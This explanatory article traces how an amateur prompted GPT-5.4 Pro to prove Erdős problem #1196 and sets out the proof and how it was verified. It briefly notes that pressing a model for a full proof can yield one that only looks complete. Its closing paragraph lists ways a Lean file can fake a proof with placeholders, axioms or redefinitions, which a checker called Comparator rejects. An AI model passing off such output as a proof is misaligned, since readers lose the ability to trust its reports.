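Price sent a single message with the problem and about 50 words of instructions. The model reasoned for 80 minutes and returned a proof. Price then had it write up the proof in LaTeX, a typesetting system. This took about another 30 minutes, according to The Decoder. He sent the result to Barreto, who thought it was special and told experts about it. Lichtman got the answer in an unexpected email, according to BBC News Mundo.

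The press accounts don't give a time of day, except that Scientific American describes "an idle Monday afternoon". The address of the chat, which Price made public, gives a more exact time. It contains the characters 69dd1c83, which equal 1,776,098,435 when read as a number in base 16, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. Computers usually keep time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and this count gives 17:40 British time on 13 April 2026. A random string of the same length would give the right day about once in 50,000 tries. The same method dates another chat to 17 April, which agrees with the date given by a commenter on Bloom's page.

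The time 17:40 is probably when Price created the public link, not when he sent the prompt. The LaTeX paper is on Overleaf, a website for writing such documents, and its project address contains the time 17:44. If the chat had begun at 17:40, Price would have created the project more than an hour before he had a proof to put in it. He most likely sent the prompt by 16:20, or by about 15:50 if the model had also finished the LaTeX version before he created the link.

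It is less certain that Price posted the proof on Bloom's site the same day. Scientific American wrote in late April that he had posted it "just over a week ago", which fits the 15th or 16th at least as well as the 13th. It is also unclear from the accounts whether he waited to hear from Barreto first.

### The chat as a record

Anyone with the link can read Price's ChatGPT conversation. After Tao wrote in the comment thread that it would be interesting to see how the model had found its approach, another commenter replied with the link. Alexeev and colleagues cite the same link in a footnote as the source for their statement that "an autonomous run" of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the theorem. A user called adamgordonbell also posted the link, with a copy of the prompt, on the technology forum Hacker News, in a discussion titled *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*.

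The page contains the prompt, the answer and the reasoning summary, which a computer scientist measured at 55 pages. The label "Thought for 80m 17s" appears between the prompt and the answer, so the 80-minute figure doesn't depend on Price's memory. The 30 minutes for the paper seem to be his own estimate.

The label also helps address a doubt raised in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread, where one user asked whether there was any way to tell which model had answered in ChatGPT's web interface. Another had selected the Pro setting, used the same prompt and got an answer with no visible thinking, and wondered if ChatGPT had quietly switched to a different model. Price's 80-minute run makes a switch to one of the quick models very unlikely.

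The published chat may not show everything Price did. It covers one conversation, so it would not include any earlier failed attempts at #1196 in other chats. A published chat also doesn't normally display the standing instructions that a user can save in ChatGPT's settings. And readers can continue a published chat in their own accounts, which creates a new page that begins with the same proof. The computer scientist did this on 17 April to question the model about its reasoning, with prompts that he had another model write. Anyone who takes the prompt from one of these later pages could easily mistake someone else's questions for Price's.

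### The prompt, part by part

The prompt in adamgordonbell's copy has three sentences before the problem and one after it. Price doesn't seem to have explained his wording in public, so the purpose of each part is a matter of interpretation.

Price began the prompt with "don't search the internet". A search would probably have led the model within seconds to Bloom's page, which labelled the problem "open" and gave Lichtman's bound of 1.399. Price and Barreto believed that GPT-5.2 gave up too easily on problems it recognised as unsolved, which was a good reason to keep the model away from the page. The instruction may also have kept the model from reading Lichtman's papers and starting where he did. One user in pr337h4m's thread thought the instruction "was key", because otherwise the model could conclude that the problem was beyond it. Another objected that the model "was trained on the internet".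 The model may well have recognised the conjecture, but Bloom's page was probably too recent to be in the training data, so the instruction could still hide the most obvious sign that the problem was unsolved.

The drawback of the instruction was that a model that doesn't search can't find an earlier proof, like the one the pair had missed for #333. Someone else had to search the literature afterwards. The instruction was also only a request, and did not switch off ChatGPT's search tool.

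The second sentence describes the task as "a test" of how well the model can craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". People who set a test usually know the answers, so the word suggests that an answer exists. This resembles what Barreto called "gaslighting", except that Price did not make the problem sound easy. He hid the fact that nobody had solved #1196, but his wording still indicated that a proof would need an unusual idea.

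The same sentence gives the subject, "number theory and primitive sets", in quotation marks. Price may have copied the phrase from a subject label on Bloom's site. It is the only part of the four sentences specific to #1196. The rest would work equally well for hundreds of other entries, and since Price and Barreto worked through problems in batches, he may have been using a template. He probably didn't write the prompt with this conjecture in mind, because he didn't know what the conjecture was.

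In the third sentence Price asked for "a full unconditional proof or disproof". Each of the main words excludes a kind of answer. "Full" excludes partial results, such as a proof that the Erdős sum is at most 1.2 + o(1). That would have been a large improvement on Lichtman's 1.399, and a model that found such a proof might reasonably have stopped there.

"Unconditional" means that the proof can't assume an unproved conjecture. Mathematicians often publish proofs that do, and #1196 had a short one available. Alexeev and colleagues show how it follows in a few steps from Lichtman's version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which covers only odd primes. They choose a large k and take a primitive set of numbers above x, where x is much larger than k. They remove the members with fewer than k odd prime factors, which are so rare beyond x that they add almost nothing to the Erdős sum. They then group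 the remaining members by how many times 2 divides them.

In the group where 2 divides each member exactly j times, divide every member by 2^j. What remains is a primitive set of odd numbers, each with at least k prime factors. The conjecture says that its Erdős sum is no larger than the sum over all odd numbers with exactly k prime factors, and that sum is close to 1/2 when k is large. Multiplying the members by 2^j again makes each term at least 2^j times smaller, so the groups together contribute at most about

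1/2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 1/2 · 2 = 1

This is the bound that Erdős and his colleagues wanted, but in April 2026 the conjecture it depends on was itself unproved. The model could have offered this argument as a conditional proof, and the word "unconditional" told it not to. (Alexeev and colleagues have since proved the conjecture, so the argument now gives a genuine second proof of #1196.)

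"Proof or disproof" leaves open whether the conjecture is true, which nobody knew at the time. If Price had asked only for a proof and the conjecture was false, the model might have produced a flawed proof instead of a counterexample. The drawback is that the model may spend time pursuing the wrong answer. It seems to have done so here, since Tao noticed in the reasoning summary that it had started looking for counterexamples at one point.

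Price didn't mention a third possibility, that the model might find neither. Someone who wanted to know how far to trust the answer might have added that an honest report of failure was acceptable. Without that, demanding a full proof can lead a language model to write something that only looks like one.

The problem came next in the prompt, but adamgordonbell's copy has only a placeholder there, the word "problem" in double braces. Bloom's page states the problem as a single question, whether the bound of 1 + o(1) holds, with the definition of a primitive set in brackets. Another user in the Hacker News discussion posted the start of an answer from GPT-5.5 Pro that fits a question of this form. It begins by confirming that "the proposed bound is true" and then introduces a result "stronger than the requested 1+o(1)". So the model was probably given the bound to prove or disprove, but no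 suggestion of how.

Price ended with a reminder that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The reminder repeats the three adjectives from the second sentence, in a slightly different order, and "unconditional" from the third. He may have repeated them because the problem statement came after the earlier instructions, and the reminder would be the last thing in the message. He may also have wanted to stop the model from settling for a standard technique, or from giving up when the standard techniques failed. One commenter in pr337h4m's thread wondered whether "stoking the model to be unconventional" was part of the success. It's impossible to tell from the chat, because it contains only one prompt and one result.

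Price's four-sentence prompt left out much of what people often include in prompts for hard tasks. He didn't ask the model to act as an expert in number theory. He didn't suggest a method or mention any earlier result, and he didn't tell it to check its work or how long to think. The prompt also had nothing like the harnesses that programmers use, which make a model plan first and let it call on tools such as Lean and Python. Another user in the thread asked whether mathematicians had anything similar.

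### Whether Price supplied any lemmas

Accounts of the prompt's length vary from nine sentences to about twenty lines. One X user quoted a version with tags for lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. If Price had given the model useful lemmas, he would have done part of its work, and calling the run autonomous would be misleading.

The sentence count is more useful than the line count, which depends on screen width and blank lines. The instructions have four sentences and Bloom's question would add one, so to reach nine, Price would have had to paste in something longer than the question. Bloom's entry also has notes on earlier results below the question, and if Price had copied the whole entry, the total would have been about ten.

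In that case the prompt would have included Lichtman's bound and the fact that the numbers with exactly k prime factors have sums approaching 1, though neither helps much with the proof. But the notes would also have shown that the question was an unsolved research problem, which the rest of Price's wording seems designed to hide. So he more likely pasted in only the question, perhaps with some of its terms spelled out.

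Physics World reports that Price gave the model the problem statement "without other information". This agrees with the copy of the prompt on Hacker News, whose four sentences contain no lemmas. The article would not be strong evidence on its own, because it wrongly places Price in the US.

The best evidence is how Alexeev and colleagues describe the use of AI in their paper. They take care to credit people for the lemmas they contributed. For their new proof that the primes have the largest Erdős sum, they report that GPT-5.4 Pro assisted, but that people came up with the central chain of divisors and suggested two of the lemmas. They report no human contribution to the first proof of #1196. They add that "a similar run" also proved #1217, the question about infinite sequences in which each number divides the next. Price and Barreto, who knew what had gone into the prompt, are co-authors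 and so had a chance to correct this description.

Price also had no obvious source for a useful lemma. He didn't know the subject, and Barreto saw the proof only after the model had finished it. The published work on primitive sets relied on the largest prime factor, and nobody had written down the approach the model used. The tags in the version on X may be empty slots in a template, meant for problems where the person prompting has something to put in them.

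### The request for a paper

The "under two hours" in The Decoder's headline about GPT-5.4 Pro's solution includes both the proof and the write-up. The 80 minutes for the proof alone is the better figure for comparing #1196 with other AI solutions, because the write-up time depends on how polished a document the user wants.

The request for a paper doesn't count against describing the proof as the result of a single prompt, because Price was asking for a new version of a proof he already had. He did not ask the model to continue an unfinished argument or repair a broken one, as he had done more than 20 times with #851. The model may have corrected or filled in some steps during the rewrite, since it took half an hour, which is long for formatting alone. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two versions. However, Alexeev and colleagues attribute the first proof to the run in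 the chat, not to the paper that Price had the model write afterwards.

A LaTeX version made the formulas easier to follow, with proper notation and numbering in a format mathematicians are used to, but the proof was still unclear. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. Tao wrote in the comment thread that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to cover the routine parts of an argument at length without stressing the most original ones.

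The format can also mislead people who don't know the subject. A wrong proof in LaTeX looks just as professional as a correct one.

The April paper is a different document from the one Price and his seven co-authors released in May. They say that people wrote and reviewed the final proofs in the May paper, using the AI's versions as starting points where appropriate.

### How Price judged the answer

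Price told Scientific American that the model had come up with "what looked like a right solution". Since he can't verify a proof himself, he must have been judging by its general appearance, as the model had given a definite answer and an argument that seemed to reach a conclusion. Charlotte McDonald made a related point in May, when Price and Lichtman were guests on the BBC programme *More or Less*. She said that the public can't make sense of mathematical output themselves, as they can with photography or journalism.

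According to Quanta Magazine, once Price had a proof, he usually pasted it into a new chat and asked the model to look for mistakes. The accounts of 13 April don't mention this step, so he may have skipped it. A clean result would have been only weak evidence that the proof was correct, because a model can easily miss a flaw in a proof of this kind.

Price was fortunate that #1196, unlike #728, needed no interpretation. The statement was precise enough that he could paste it in without understanding it and still get an answer to the right question. In the comment thread, he cautiously called the result a "one-shot (supposed) solution", and he left it to Barreto and the mathematicians to determine whether it was correct.

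## The proof, step by step

Price could not check the model's proof, but a reader who knows logarithms and a little calculus can follow the version that Alexeev and colleagues published in May. The proof uses a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps dividing until it reaches 1. The numbers along the way form a divisibility chain, which contains at most one member of a primitive set. The hard part is choosing the odds of each step so that this fact limits the Erdős sum to about 1.

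### Random chains before #1196

Mathematicians had used random chains in this way for decades. Suppose you want as many subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4} as possible, with no subset containing another. Start with the whole set and remove its elements in random order until nothing is left. After two removals, you have one of the six two-element subsets, each with probability 1/6. In general, a given k-element subset appears with probability 1/C(4, k), which is never below 1/6.

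The chain can't pass through two members of your collection, because one would contain the other. The probabilities of meeting the different members therefore add up to at most 1. Since each is at least 1/6, the collection has at most six members.

This is the LYM method, named after David Lubell, Koichi Yamamoto and Lev Meshalkin. It also applies directly to some sets of numbers. For example, the divisors of 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 correspond to the subsets of {2, 3, 5, 7}, and one divisor divides another when its subset is contained in the other's. So a primitive set of divisors of 210 has at most six members, and 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35 form a set of that size.

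For #1196, the chain should pass through each number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), because the probabilities for a primitive set's members then add up to roughly its Erdős sum. Removing a prime factor at random, with equal odds for each, gives quite different probabilities.

If the conjecture was true, a suitable random chain had to exist. Alexeev and colleagues derive this from a theorem of Richard Stanley and a standard duality argument. If every number has a weight, and the weights in any primitive set add up to at most M, then some random chain passes through each number n with probability at least n's weight divided by M. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the chain.

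### The von Mangoldt function

The model's choice of odds came from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes:

Λ(q) = log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise

So Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, Λ(3) and Λ(9) equal log 3, and Λ(6) is 0 because 6 has two different prime factors. Λ(1) is also 0.

The proof depends on one identity:

sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n = log n

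To see why it holds, suppose that the prime p appears a times in n. The divisors p, p², ..., p^a each contribute log p, for a total of a · log p. Adding these totals for all the primes in n gives the logarithm of their product, which is n. For example, the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Only 2, 3 and 4 contribute, and

log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12

Scientific American reported that the model used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. The formula was presumably this identity.

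### The walk from 12

Dividing both sides by log n turns the identity into a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The von Mangoldt walk uses them as its odds:

from n, move to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n

From 12, the walk can divide by 2, by 4 or by 3. It moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.442. It then applies the same rule to the new number and stops at 1. There are five possible walks:

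| Walk | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0.108 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0.171 |
| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.279 |

For the primitive set {3, 4}, the walk passes through 3 with probability 0.108 + 0.279 = 0.387 and through 4 with probability 0.442. No walk passes through both, since 3 doesn't divide 4, so the probability of meeting the set is 0.387 + 0.442 = 0.829. For any primitive set and any starting number, the sum of these probabilities is at most 1.

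A walk can also jump over a primitive set without meeting it. For example, the walk 12, 3, 1 starts by dividing by 4, which takes it from three prime factors to one, so it never visits a number with exactly two. The proof still works because it needs only an upper limit on the number of meetings.

### Choosing where the walks begin

A walk from 12 visits only divisors of 12. The proof has to apply to every primitive set of large numbers, so it starts walks from many numbers at once.

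Suppose first that all members of the primitive set A lie between x and some cutoff X. Give each whole number n in this range a starting mass b(n), which need not be a probability. The mass moves downwards and divides at each step according to the odds of the walk. Section 4 of the paper by Alexeev and colleagues chooses the starting masses so that the total mass passing through each n in the range, whether it starts there or arrives from above, is exactly

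1/(n log n)

This is the target for n. If a multiple nq has met its target, a fraction Λ(q)/log(nq) of its mass moves to n, so n receives

1/(nq log(nq)) · Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq))

where log² means the square of the logarithm. The starting mass only has to make up the difference:

b(n) = 1/(n log n) − sum of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) over q from 2 to X/n

We can work out the starting masses from the largest number down. Numbers above X/2 have no multiples in the range, so they receive no mass and start with their full target. Once the masses at the larger numbers equal their targets, the formula gives the starting mass for each smaller number.

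A tiny example shows the accounting. Let x be 4 and X be 12:

| n | Target | Arrives from above | Starting mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.035 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.084 |
| 7 to 12, together | 0.299 | 0 | 0.299 |

The 4 receives mass from 8 and 12, the 5 from 10, and the 6 from 12. The starting masses add up to 0.639.

Each walk meets A at most once. The total mass passing through members of A therefore can't exceed the total starting mass, whichever primitive set A is. But the mass passing through a member a is 1/(a log a), its term in the Erdős sum. So

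f(A) ≤ total starting mass

In the example, every primitive set of numbers from 4 to 12 has an Erdős sum of at most 0.639. The largest actual sum is about 0.560, for the set 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11.

### Why no starting mass is negative

The argument fails if some b(n) is negative, because a negative mass passing through no member of A could pull the total below the Erdős sum. So the mass arriving at n must never exceed its target. Removing the cutoff only adds to the arriving mass, so it is enough to show that, with q running over all whole numbers from 2,

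log n · (sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))) ≤ 1

The squared logarithm is awkward, but an integral replaces it with powers. For any a above 1,

1/log² a = integral of t · a^(−t) from t = 0 to infinity

Put a = nq and write S(t) for the sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+t) over all q. The left-hand side becomes

log n · (integral of t · n^(−t) · S(t) from t = 0 to infinity)

If S(t) is at most 1/t, the factor t cancels. The integral of n^(−t) is 1/log n, so the whole expression is at most 1, as required.

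It remains to bound S(t), and here the identity for Λ helps again. Let ζ(s) be the Riemann zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., for s above 1. Multiply it by the sum of Λ(q)/q^s and collect the terms with the same denominator n^s. Their numerators add up to the sum of Λ(q) over the divisors of n, which is log n. The product is therefore the sum of log n/n^s, and this is −ζ′(s), where ζ′ is the derivative of ζ. With s = 1 + t,

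S(t) = −ζ′(1 + t)/ζ(1 + t)

Alexeev and colleagues compare ζ with a similar sum whose signs alternate:

η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + ... = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s)

As s grows, η(s) rises from log 2, about 0.693, towards 1. Taking logarithms of the last equation and differentiating gives

S(t) = log 2/(2^t − 1) − η′(1 + t)/η(1 + t)

The last fraction is never negative, because η never decreases. So S(t) is at most log 2/(2^t − 1), which is at most 1/t because 2^t − 1 is at least t · log 2.

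Keeping log 2/(2^t − 1) instead of 1/t gives a slightly better bound. If n = 2^u, the arriving mass is at most u/(u + 1/2) of the target. For n near a million, u is about 20, so at least 2.4% of the target must start at n itself.

### Adding up the starting mass

All the mass starts at x or above and ends at 1, and the walks only go down. So each unit of mass crosses below x exactly once, and the total mass that crosses equals the starting mass. In the small example, a mass of 0.639 crosses below 4.

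It is easier to add up the crossings. Group them by the number n, now below x, on which the walk lands. The previous number was nq, at least x, so the total is at most

sum over n below x of (1/n) · (sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over q with nq ≥ x)

This drops the condition that nq is at most X, which can only increase the total.

Another theorem of Mertens gives the inner sum. It states that

sum of Λ(q)/q over q up to t = log t + O(1)

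where O(1) is an error that stays below a fixed size. At t = 10, for instance, the sum is 1.69 and log t is 2.30. In other words, if you place the values of Λ(q)/q along a line according to log q, each unit of length holds about 1 on average.

Let v = log(nq). The inner sum starts at v = log x, or slightly above it when n is close to x. Since the values of Λ(q)/q are spread evenly on average, it is at most about

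integral of 1/v² from v = log x to infinity = 1/log x

with an error of O(1/log² x). This doesn't depend on n. The remaining sum of 1/n over n below x is log x + O(1), so

f(A) ≤ (log x + O(1)) · (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x)

The bound no longer depends on the cutoff X. If A is infinite, the bound holds for the part of A below any cutoff, so it holds for all of A. This completes the proof of the conjecture.

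### The same proof as a flow

The argument can also be written without probability. Alexeev and colleagues draw an arrow from nq to n and send a flow of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) along it. The identity for Λ makes the outflow from n exactly 1/(n log n), and Mertens's theorem makes the inflow the same up to an error of O(1/(n log² n)).

Let Ω be the set of numbers at least x that divide some member of A. All flow into a member a of A comes from outside Ω. If some came from a multiple aq inside Ω, then aq would divide a member of A, and a would be a proper divisor of that member, which is impossible in a primitive set. The inflow to Ω is therefore at least f(A), up to a small error.

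Any flow that leaves Ω goes to a divisor of a member of A. That divisor must be below x, since otherwise it would still be in Ω. The calculation above limits this outflow to 1 + O(1/log x). The small imbalances inside Ω add up to O(1/log x), so f(A) is at most 1 + O(1/log x). This version has no starting masses, so their signs don't need to be checked.

### What the largest-prime method lost

The older method, which repeatedly divides by the largest prime factor, is also a walk of this kind, but a deterministic one. Its flaw is that it does not keep the target 1/(n log n) in balance.

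Suppose every multiple of n has met its target, and let P be the largest prime factor of n. Under this walk, n receives mass only from np with p at least P. When P is large, the arriving mass is about

log(1 + log n/log P)

times the target for n. If n is prime, this is log 2, or about 0.69. If n is the product of four primes of similar size, it is about log 5, or 1.61. Such a number would need a negative starting mass.

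In Tao's blog post on the May paper, Alexeev and colleagues describe this as a bias. Repeatedly removing the largest prime factor tends to select numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected. The weight that stays in balance is close to 1/(n log P) instead of 1/(n log n).

One can reverse the walk so that it starts at 1 and multiplies by primes that never decrease. It goes from 1 to 2 with probability 1/2, then from 2 to 6 with probability 1/6, so it reaches 6 with probability 1/12, which is the share of whole numbers that are L-multiples of 6. Erdős's 1935 argument amounts to this walk, and it loses a factor of e^γ at the end by replacing log P with log n.

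The von Mangoldt walk also prefers large primes, but it doesn't insist on them. From 202 = 2 · 101 it removes 101 with probability 0.87 and 2 with probability 0.13. And the mass arriving at n,

(1/n) · (sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)))

depends only on the size of n, not on its prime factors. Compare 30,029, which is prime, with 30,030 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13. If there is no cutoff, the von Mangoldt walk brings each of them about 95% of its target. The largest-prime walk brings the first about 69% and the second about 160%.

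A commenter on Bloom's page said the method works so well because the target depends only on the size of n, and nothing in the walk's recurrence reintroduces the factors of n.

### A weight in exact balance

The target 1/(n log n) is only nearly in balance, which is why the proof needs starting masses throughout the range. A slightly different weight needs only one starting point. It is ν_Λ(1) = 1 and, for n above 1,

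ν_Λ(n) = integral of log n/(ζ(s) n^s) from s = 1 to infinity

If each multiple nq carries mass ν_Λ(nq), the amount that moves to n is exactly ν_Λ(n). To check this for n above 1, multiply ν_Λ(nq) by Λ(q)/log(nq), which cancels the logarithm, and add over q. The sum of Λ(q)/q^s is −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), so the arriving mass is

integral of −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)² n^s) from s = 1 to infinity

The factor −ζ′(s)/ζ(s)² is the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Integration by parts moves the derivative to n^(−s) and turns the expression into ν_Λ(n). The boundary terms vanish because 1/ζ(s) tends to 0 as s approaches 1 and n^(−s) tends to 0 as s grows.

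This balance lets one run the von Mangoldt walk upwards from 1. From n, move to nq with probability

ν_Λ(nq)/ν_Λ(n) · Λ(q)/log(nq)

These probabilities add up to 1 because of the balance. The walk reaches n by a final step from some n/q. If it reaches each n/q with probability ν_Λ(n/q), then it reaches n through n/q with probability ν_Λ(n) · Λ(q)/log n. Adding over q gives ν_Λ(n), again by the identity for Λ. Since the walk starts at 1 with probability 1, it follows by induction that it reaches every n with probability ν_Λ(n).

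An upward walk is also a divisibility chain, so for every primitive set A,

sum of ν_Λ(n) over all n in A ≤ 1

This inequality has no error term and no condition on the size of the members. Even the primes have a total slightly below 1, because the first step from 1 sometimes goes to 4, 8 or another prime power and misses them. To recover #1196, one uses the fact that

ν_Λ(n) = (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)) · 1/(n log n)

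For members above x, the two weights therefore differ by a factor close to 1, and the Erdős sum is at most 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

The integral also has a probabilistic meaning. For each s above 1, there is a random positive integer that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s). This integer is almost always 1 when s is large, and it tends to grow without limit as s approaches 1. Alexeev and colleagues combine these random integers into a single process that moves from each number to one of its smaller divisors as s increases. The process leaves n at the rate log n and moves to n/q with the von Mangoldt odds. Over a tiny increase ds, the chance that it is at n and leaves is log n/(ζ(s) n^s) · ds. Integrating this over all s above 1 gives ν_Λ(n), the probability that the process ever visits n.

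A simpler walk would remove one prime at a time instead of dividing by prime powers such as 4, with the odds for p proportional to log p times the number of times p appears in n. The comment thread on Bloom's page includes an exactly balanced weight for that walk too, found by Barreto. The walk never jumps over the numbers with exactly k prime factors, and their weights add up to exactly 1. But Barreto's weight contains a factor of 1/a! for each prime that appears a times, so it isn't close to 1/(n log n) for every n and doesn't directly prove #1196. A commenter suspected that the same walk has another balanced weight that is close to 1/(n log n) for every n, though perhaps without a neat formula.

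Allowing prime powers probably limits how small the error can get. Sothanaphan, who wrote up #728, used GPT to improve the bound from section 4 to 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x). At x = 1,000,000, γ/log x is about 0.042. The numbers with exactly 20 prime factors also begin near a million, but their sum is within about 0.000025 of 1. Alexeev and colleagues think the true error may be much smaller than 1/log x, and that the von Mangoldt walk may not be the ideal way to prove it, because the walk jumps over sets like the numbers with exactly 20 prime factors.

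### What came from the model and what people added

The model came up with the central idea, the switch to the von Mangoldt walk. In Tao's blog post, Alexeev and colleagues call this switch "the key innovation" and credit it to the AI-assisted proofs, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The comment thread on Bloom's page also describes the von Mangoldt process as a prominent feature of Price's run. The run also produced a complete proof.

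Accounts differ on how openly the model used probability. The Decoder reported that Barreto credited the model with the Markov chain technique. (A Markov chain is a random sequence whose next step depends only on the current position, like the walks above.) But Castelvecchi reported that GPT worked in the problem's original language and, citing Tao, that its link between numbers and probability was implicit. Both accounts can be true, because the flow version uses the same weights to prove the theorem without a random walk.

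The steps in section 4 are harder to attribute, because Alexeev and colleagues don't mark which lines they kept from the AI's versions. They do acknowledge human help in their new proof about the primes, mainly with the downward chain, the bound on S(t) and the resulting limit on arriving mass. Section 4 uses all three, so the model's original proof of #1196 probably differed at the point where the published one shows that no starting mass is negative.

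It may still have had a similar plan. The computer scientist who questioned the model on 17 April posted a summary on Bloom's page that mentions a "predecessor recurrence" and a "manageable source mass". These sound like the rule for mass arriving from above and the total starting mass. But another model wrote the summary, so it is weaker evidence than the proof.

Price's run did not produce the formula for ν_Λ. Tao conjectured in the thread that an exactly balanced weight existed, George Lowther proved that it did, and Barreto and the mathematician Will Sawin independently found the formula. Some repeat runs of the model also found it. People also recognised the largest-prime method as a walk of the same kind, which explained where the factor e^γ came from. Lichtman told Scientific American that he and Tao had shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. They and their co-authors used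 ChatGPT for part of the later work, and five of the remarks in the May paper were based on its suggestions.

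## How the answer was checked

When GPT-5.4 Pro returned its proof on 13 April, the only person who had seen it could not tell whether it was right. The Decoder described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only one or two per cent had succeeded, though that figure predates GPT-5.4 Pro, which may have done better. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard University, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce "something that looks pretty convincing", and that finding out whether it contains a mistake takes a lot of time.

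When so few answers are correct, one reader's approval is weak evidence that a proof is right. Suppose that 2 answers in 100 are correct, the other 98 all look like complete proofs, and a careful reader wrongly accepts one bad proof in ten. That reader accepts the 2 good proofs and about 10 bad ones. A second reader who is equally fallible but makes different mistakes accepts about one of those 10, and a third probably accepts none.

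### Barreto's reading

Barreto was the first reader who could follow the argument. According to Scientific American, he reviewed Price's message and realised they had something special. He was only in his second year at Cambridge, but the proof needs little more than Mertens's theorems and the von Mangoldt function, which a keen student of analytic number theory knows. It was also short enough for one person to check line by line in an evening. Physics World says the route to the proof took less than a page, and Castelvecchi reports that models at the time could produce proofs of three or four pages at most.

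Barreto could check that each step followed from the one before. He was less able to judge whether someone had already used the method, as he had learned from problem #333. He was also Price's friend, had a share in the result, and expected to join the company that made the model, so no journal would have chosen him as a referee. Passing the proof on to people who knew the field was probably the most useful thing he did that day.

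### What the experts could see

Lichtman knew where the earlier approaches broke down, which gave him quick tests that an outsider lacks. For example, his L-primitive sets have Erdős sums of up to about 1.781, so an argument that works equally well for them can't correctly prove a bound of 1. The von Mangoldt walk argument passes this test because it relies on the walk meeting a primitive set at most once, which isn't true of every L-primitive set. The walk can go from 6 to 3, for instance, so it can meet the L-primitive set {3, 6} twice.

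Lichtman was complaining about the writing when he told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and needed an expert to interpret it. Physics World quotes a post in which he said that, after reading the proof, he would call it "a Book Proof", a phrase from Erdős, who imagined a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. The two remarks are consistent if the output contained an excellent argument but explained it badly.

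The readers' expertise mattered because a less expert reader might have given up on the text, or confirmed the steps without noticing that the method was new. Experts can still be wrong, though, and Lichtman had wanted this conjecture to be true for years.

### The thread and the shorter proof

The comment thread on Bloom's site brought in more readers. Quanta Magazine describes how some problems drew detailed mathematical discussions between strangers. In the thread for #1196, readers also corrected one another. In May somebody shared a poster about the result, drawn by ChatGPT. Another user, with help from GPT-5.5 Thinking, listed its mistakes, including a step of the random walk that led to the wrong number. A later comment on Bloom's page made a smaller correction, changing the upper bound on the chance of meeting a primitive set from 1 + o(1) to 1, because a probability cannot exceed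 1.

A commenter also challenged Tao's statement that earlier work began by moving the problem to a continuous setting. The commenter said that Erdős's 1935 argument sorts whole numbers into groups and is not continuous, and Tao rephrased his point.

This checking falls short of a referee's report, because commenters don't have to read the whole proof, and a step no one mentions may be one that everyone skipped. The thread helped most when its users found the exactly balanced weight. This gave them a second derivation of the theorem, so the result no longer depended on Price's chat being free of errors.

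By late April, Tao and Lichtman had also shortened the model's proof. They had to understand each step well enough to know which ones they could drop, so they would probably have noticed a serious gap. But the correctness of the shorter proof doesn't guarantee that every line of the original is correct. In the blog post announcing the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. He writes that AI tools made the first two "extremely rapid" for #1196, while digesting the proof was slower and needed experts.

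### Gauss and the Lean proof

Computers did most of the verification that Tao calls rapid. The Decoder wrote in its early report that formal verification was under way. By 29 April, Bloom's site listed the problem as solved, with a proof verified in Lean, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. The listing therefore came at most 16 days after Price's prompt.

Castelvecchi credits Barreto with running the formalization, using software from Math, Inc., a start-up in California. According to Asher (2026), in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, Barreto had already formalized another proof in Lean by the end of January, the proof of #1051 by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

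Math, Inc.'s program, Gauss, is an AI agent that translates mathematics written for people into Lean, where every step must be justified explicitly. The results are very long. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) describes a formalization that reached 500,000 lines before Gauss cut it to about 200,000. Math, Inc. reports that an earlier project on the prime number theorem produced about 25,000 lines, with people supplying some of the structure and reviewing key lemmas.

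If Gauss writes a false step in the proof, Lean rejects the step and Gauss has to try again. Nobody has to trust Gauss, which is the main advantage over asking a second chatbot to check the proof.

Few AI proofs could be formalized and certified automatically by software in the spring of 2026, and Castelvecchi calls #1196 "a rare one". He contrasts it with First Proof, a February trial in which specialists posed questions from their own unpublished work. Only one of the submitted solutions had a Lean verification, and in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were right. Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that for many areas of mathematics "the building blocks are still missing in Lean". The proof of #1196 uses old, elementary building blocks, which probably made it easier to formalize.

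Adamczewski and Bloom list ways a Lean file can appear to prove a theorem without doing so. It may contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, add the desired result as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Their benchmark uses a program called Comparator, which rejects files that do any of these and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. One still has to trust Comparator, the sandbox it runs in, and the small core of Lean that checks proofs.

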